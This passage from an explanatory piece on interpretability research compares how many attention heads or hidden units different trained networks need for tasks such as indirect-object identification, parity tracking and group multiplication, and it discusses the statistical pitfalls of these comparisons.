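In each seed model, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs passed the 0.9 threshold. GPT-2 small had no such pair. Its count of four at 0.95 covers only the 14 selected heads, while the other counts cover all 144 heads.

These numbers are much smaller than the 26 heads of the original IOI circuit because He and colleagues changed outputs only at the last word. This excludes duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads, which act at earlier words. The method finds the smallest set of heads whose outputs at the last word can switch the answer. In GPT-2 small, these are three of the four S-inhibition heads, which fits their role of steering the name movers.

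GPT-2 small differs from the other five models in more than its seed. OpenAI trained it on its own collection of web pages, while the Stanford group used an open imitation of that collection and its own training recipe. The Stanford models also divide the attention scores in each layer by an extra factor that grows with the layer's number. Any of these differences could explain why the best pair of heads works on 46.6% of prompt pairs in GPT-2 small but on at least 90.5% in each of the Stanford models.

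In all five seed models, which differ only by chance, one head of the pair is in layer 8 and the other is in layer 9 or 10. In GPT-2 small, layer 8 contains S-inhibition heads, and layers 9 and 10 contain the name movers. The seed models may well use one head of each kind, but He and colleagues did not classify these heads. Path patching from the layer-8 head to the later one would show whether they are connected as in GPT-2 small.

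### Why the count changes

The five seed models have circuits of equal size at a threshold of 0.9, where all need two heads, but not at 0.95, where two of them need three. Even a threshold of 0.91 would separate them, because the best pairs in seeds 49 and 343 pass 0.9 by less than one percentage point. Circuit sizes can therefore differ by a whole head even though the success rates differ only modestly, from 90.5 to 97.5%.

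The number of heads needed can also change within a single training run. He and colleagues tested seed 21 at five points over the second half of its training, when its accuracy stayed between 98.5 and 99.2%. The best pair of heads succeeded at rates of 95.8, 93.7, 94.4, 94.0 and 96.3%, so the number of heads needed to reach the 0.95 threshold went from two to three and back to two. At that threshold, the differences between seeds are no larger than the differences between these points in one run.

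Too few prompts can also create a false difference. He et al. considered cases where the best set of heads fell half a percentage point short of the threshold. Evaluating every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and taking the best result led to the false conclusion that a set met the threshold 38% of the time, and 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts. With so many sets to choose from, one usually scores too high by chance. Studies that compare circuit sizes between models using about 100 prompts are vulnerable to this error unless the sets clearly differ.

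He and colleagues repeated the seed comparison on a task simple enough that they could test every possible set of components. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a sequence of zeros and ones and report after each digit whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 were perfectly accurate.

As with IOI, the researchers transferred part of one run into another. Suppose the network has processed 101, which has an even number of ones, in the base run and 100, which has an odd number, in the donor run. The researchers give some of the hidden units in the base run their donor values, then continue with 010. If those units encode whether the number of ones is odd or even, the network should now output "even", as it would for 100010, instead of "odd", as it would for 101010. At a threshold of 0.9, ten networks needed two units transferred, nineteen needed three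 and one needed four.

This shows that networks with perfect behaviour can differ in how many components carry a piece of information, though they may still use the same algorithm. The obvious way to do this task is to keep track of whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, and switch whenever another one arrives. A network could follow this procedure whether it stored that information in two units or four. The same could be true of the heads in the language models, since two heads in one model might together do what three do in another.

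### Head counts in larger models

He and colleagues also counted heads in seven larger models from three families: Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Hugging Face's SmolLM2 and IBM's Granite 3.1. The results show how precisely such counts can be made in models with hundreds of heads, but they don't test the effect of the seed because the models differ in size, data and training method.

Testing every subset was impossible, so an automatic search proposed small sets of heads, and the researchers tested these on newly generated prompts until they could conclude, with at most a 5% chance of error for each claim, that one of the sets passed the threshold. The size of that set is an upper limit on the size of the smallest passing set. For a lower limit, they showed in the same way that no single head passed and, in some models, that no pair did, which meant testing up to 165,600 pairs. The table gives the resulting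 ranges at a threshold of 0.9. The recall task is to name a country's capital, and the multiple-choice task is to pick the option with the colour of an object just described.

| Model | Parameters | IOI | Recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 0.36 billion | 3 | 3–5 | couldn't do the task |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 3–4 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 3–5 | 2 | 3 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 2–4 | 2–6 | 2–3 |
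| Granite 3.1 | 2.5 billion | 2–4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 3–6 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 billion | 2–7 | not tested | not tested |

He and colleagues emphasize the recall task, where the middle-sized of the three Qwen models needs exactly two heads and the other two need three, although all three answer at least 99.9% of the questions correctly. For IOI, the table gives no evidence of a difference. Every range includes three, so all seven models could need three heads, the same number as in GPT-2 small.

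Equal counts wouldn't prove that the circuits are the same either. Three heads could all be S-inhibition heads in one model but a mix of S-inhibition heads and name movers in another. The method certifies how many heads are enough to carry the answer at the last word, but establishing what each head does would require further tests.

### One family of algorithms with several choices

In this literature, researchers have described the full range of solutions that different seeds can produce only for small networks that learn group operations. The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained shared a general algorithm but differed in which representations they used and the order in which their circuits developed.

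That contrasts with the regular timing of previous-token heads in Pythia, probably because a network learning a group has several equally good ways to get the answer, and small differences at the start determine which it learns first. A language model has no comparable set of alternatives to previous-token heads, because information about the preceding token is useful almost everywhere in text and attending to the previous position is the direct way to get it. If this explanation is right, results should vary most across seeds on tasks with many equivalent solutions. Researchers could test this by designing tasks with a known number of solutions.

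*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2023) disputes the description of the general algorithm. It argues that networks trained on groups of rearrangements multiply by using cosets rather than the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as all the rearrangements of five objects that leave the fifth in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed rearrangement gives a coset. For this subgroup, one coset contains all the rearrangements that move the fifth object to position 2.

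A network can work out the product of two rearrangements just from which cosets they belong to. To find where "first b, then a" sends object i, it can check each possible intermediate position k. If b moves i to k, and a moves whatever is at k to j, then the product moves i to j. Each of these conditions holds exactly when b or a, respectively, belongs to a certain coset.

The same calculation can also be written with matrices, which makes the two accounts hard to tell apart. Let a_jk be 1 if a moves position k to j, and 0 otherwise. The entry for the combination is then

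(ab)_ji = Σₖ a_jk · b_ki

This is ordinary matrix multiplication, and it also counts the intermediate positions that satisfy both coset conditions. The five-by-five matrices in this example combine a four-dimensional irreducible representation, one of those a network could learn, with a part that is the same for every rearrangement. A network that tracks these cosets would therefore have activations that look like that representation, and removing the representation would also destroy the network's ability to multiply.

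Finding a representation in the activations, or ablating it, is therefore not enough to decide between the two algorithms. Researchers would need a finer test, such as checking whether individual neurons respond to membership in a coset or vary smoothly with the entries of a matrix. Whichever account is correct, the 50 runs that Chughtai and colleagues compared differed in which representations they contained. But those runs can be called one algorithm with different settings only if the algorithm has been described correctly, and two groups of researchers disagreed about it even for networks small enough to analyse completely.
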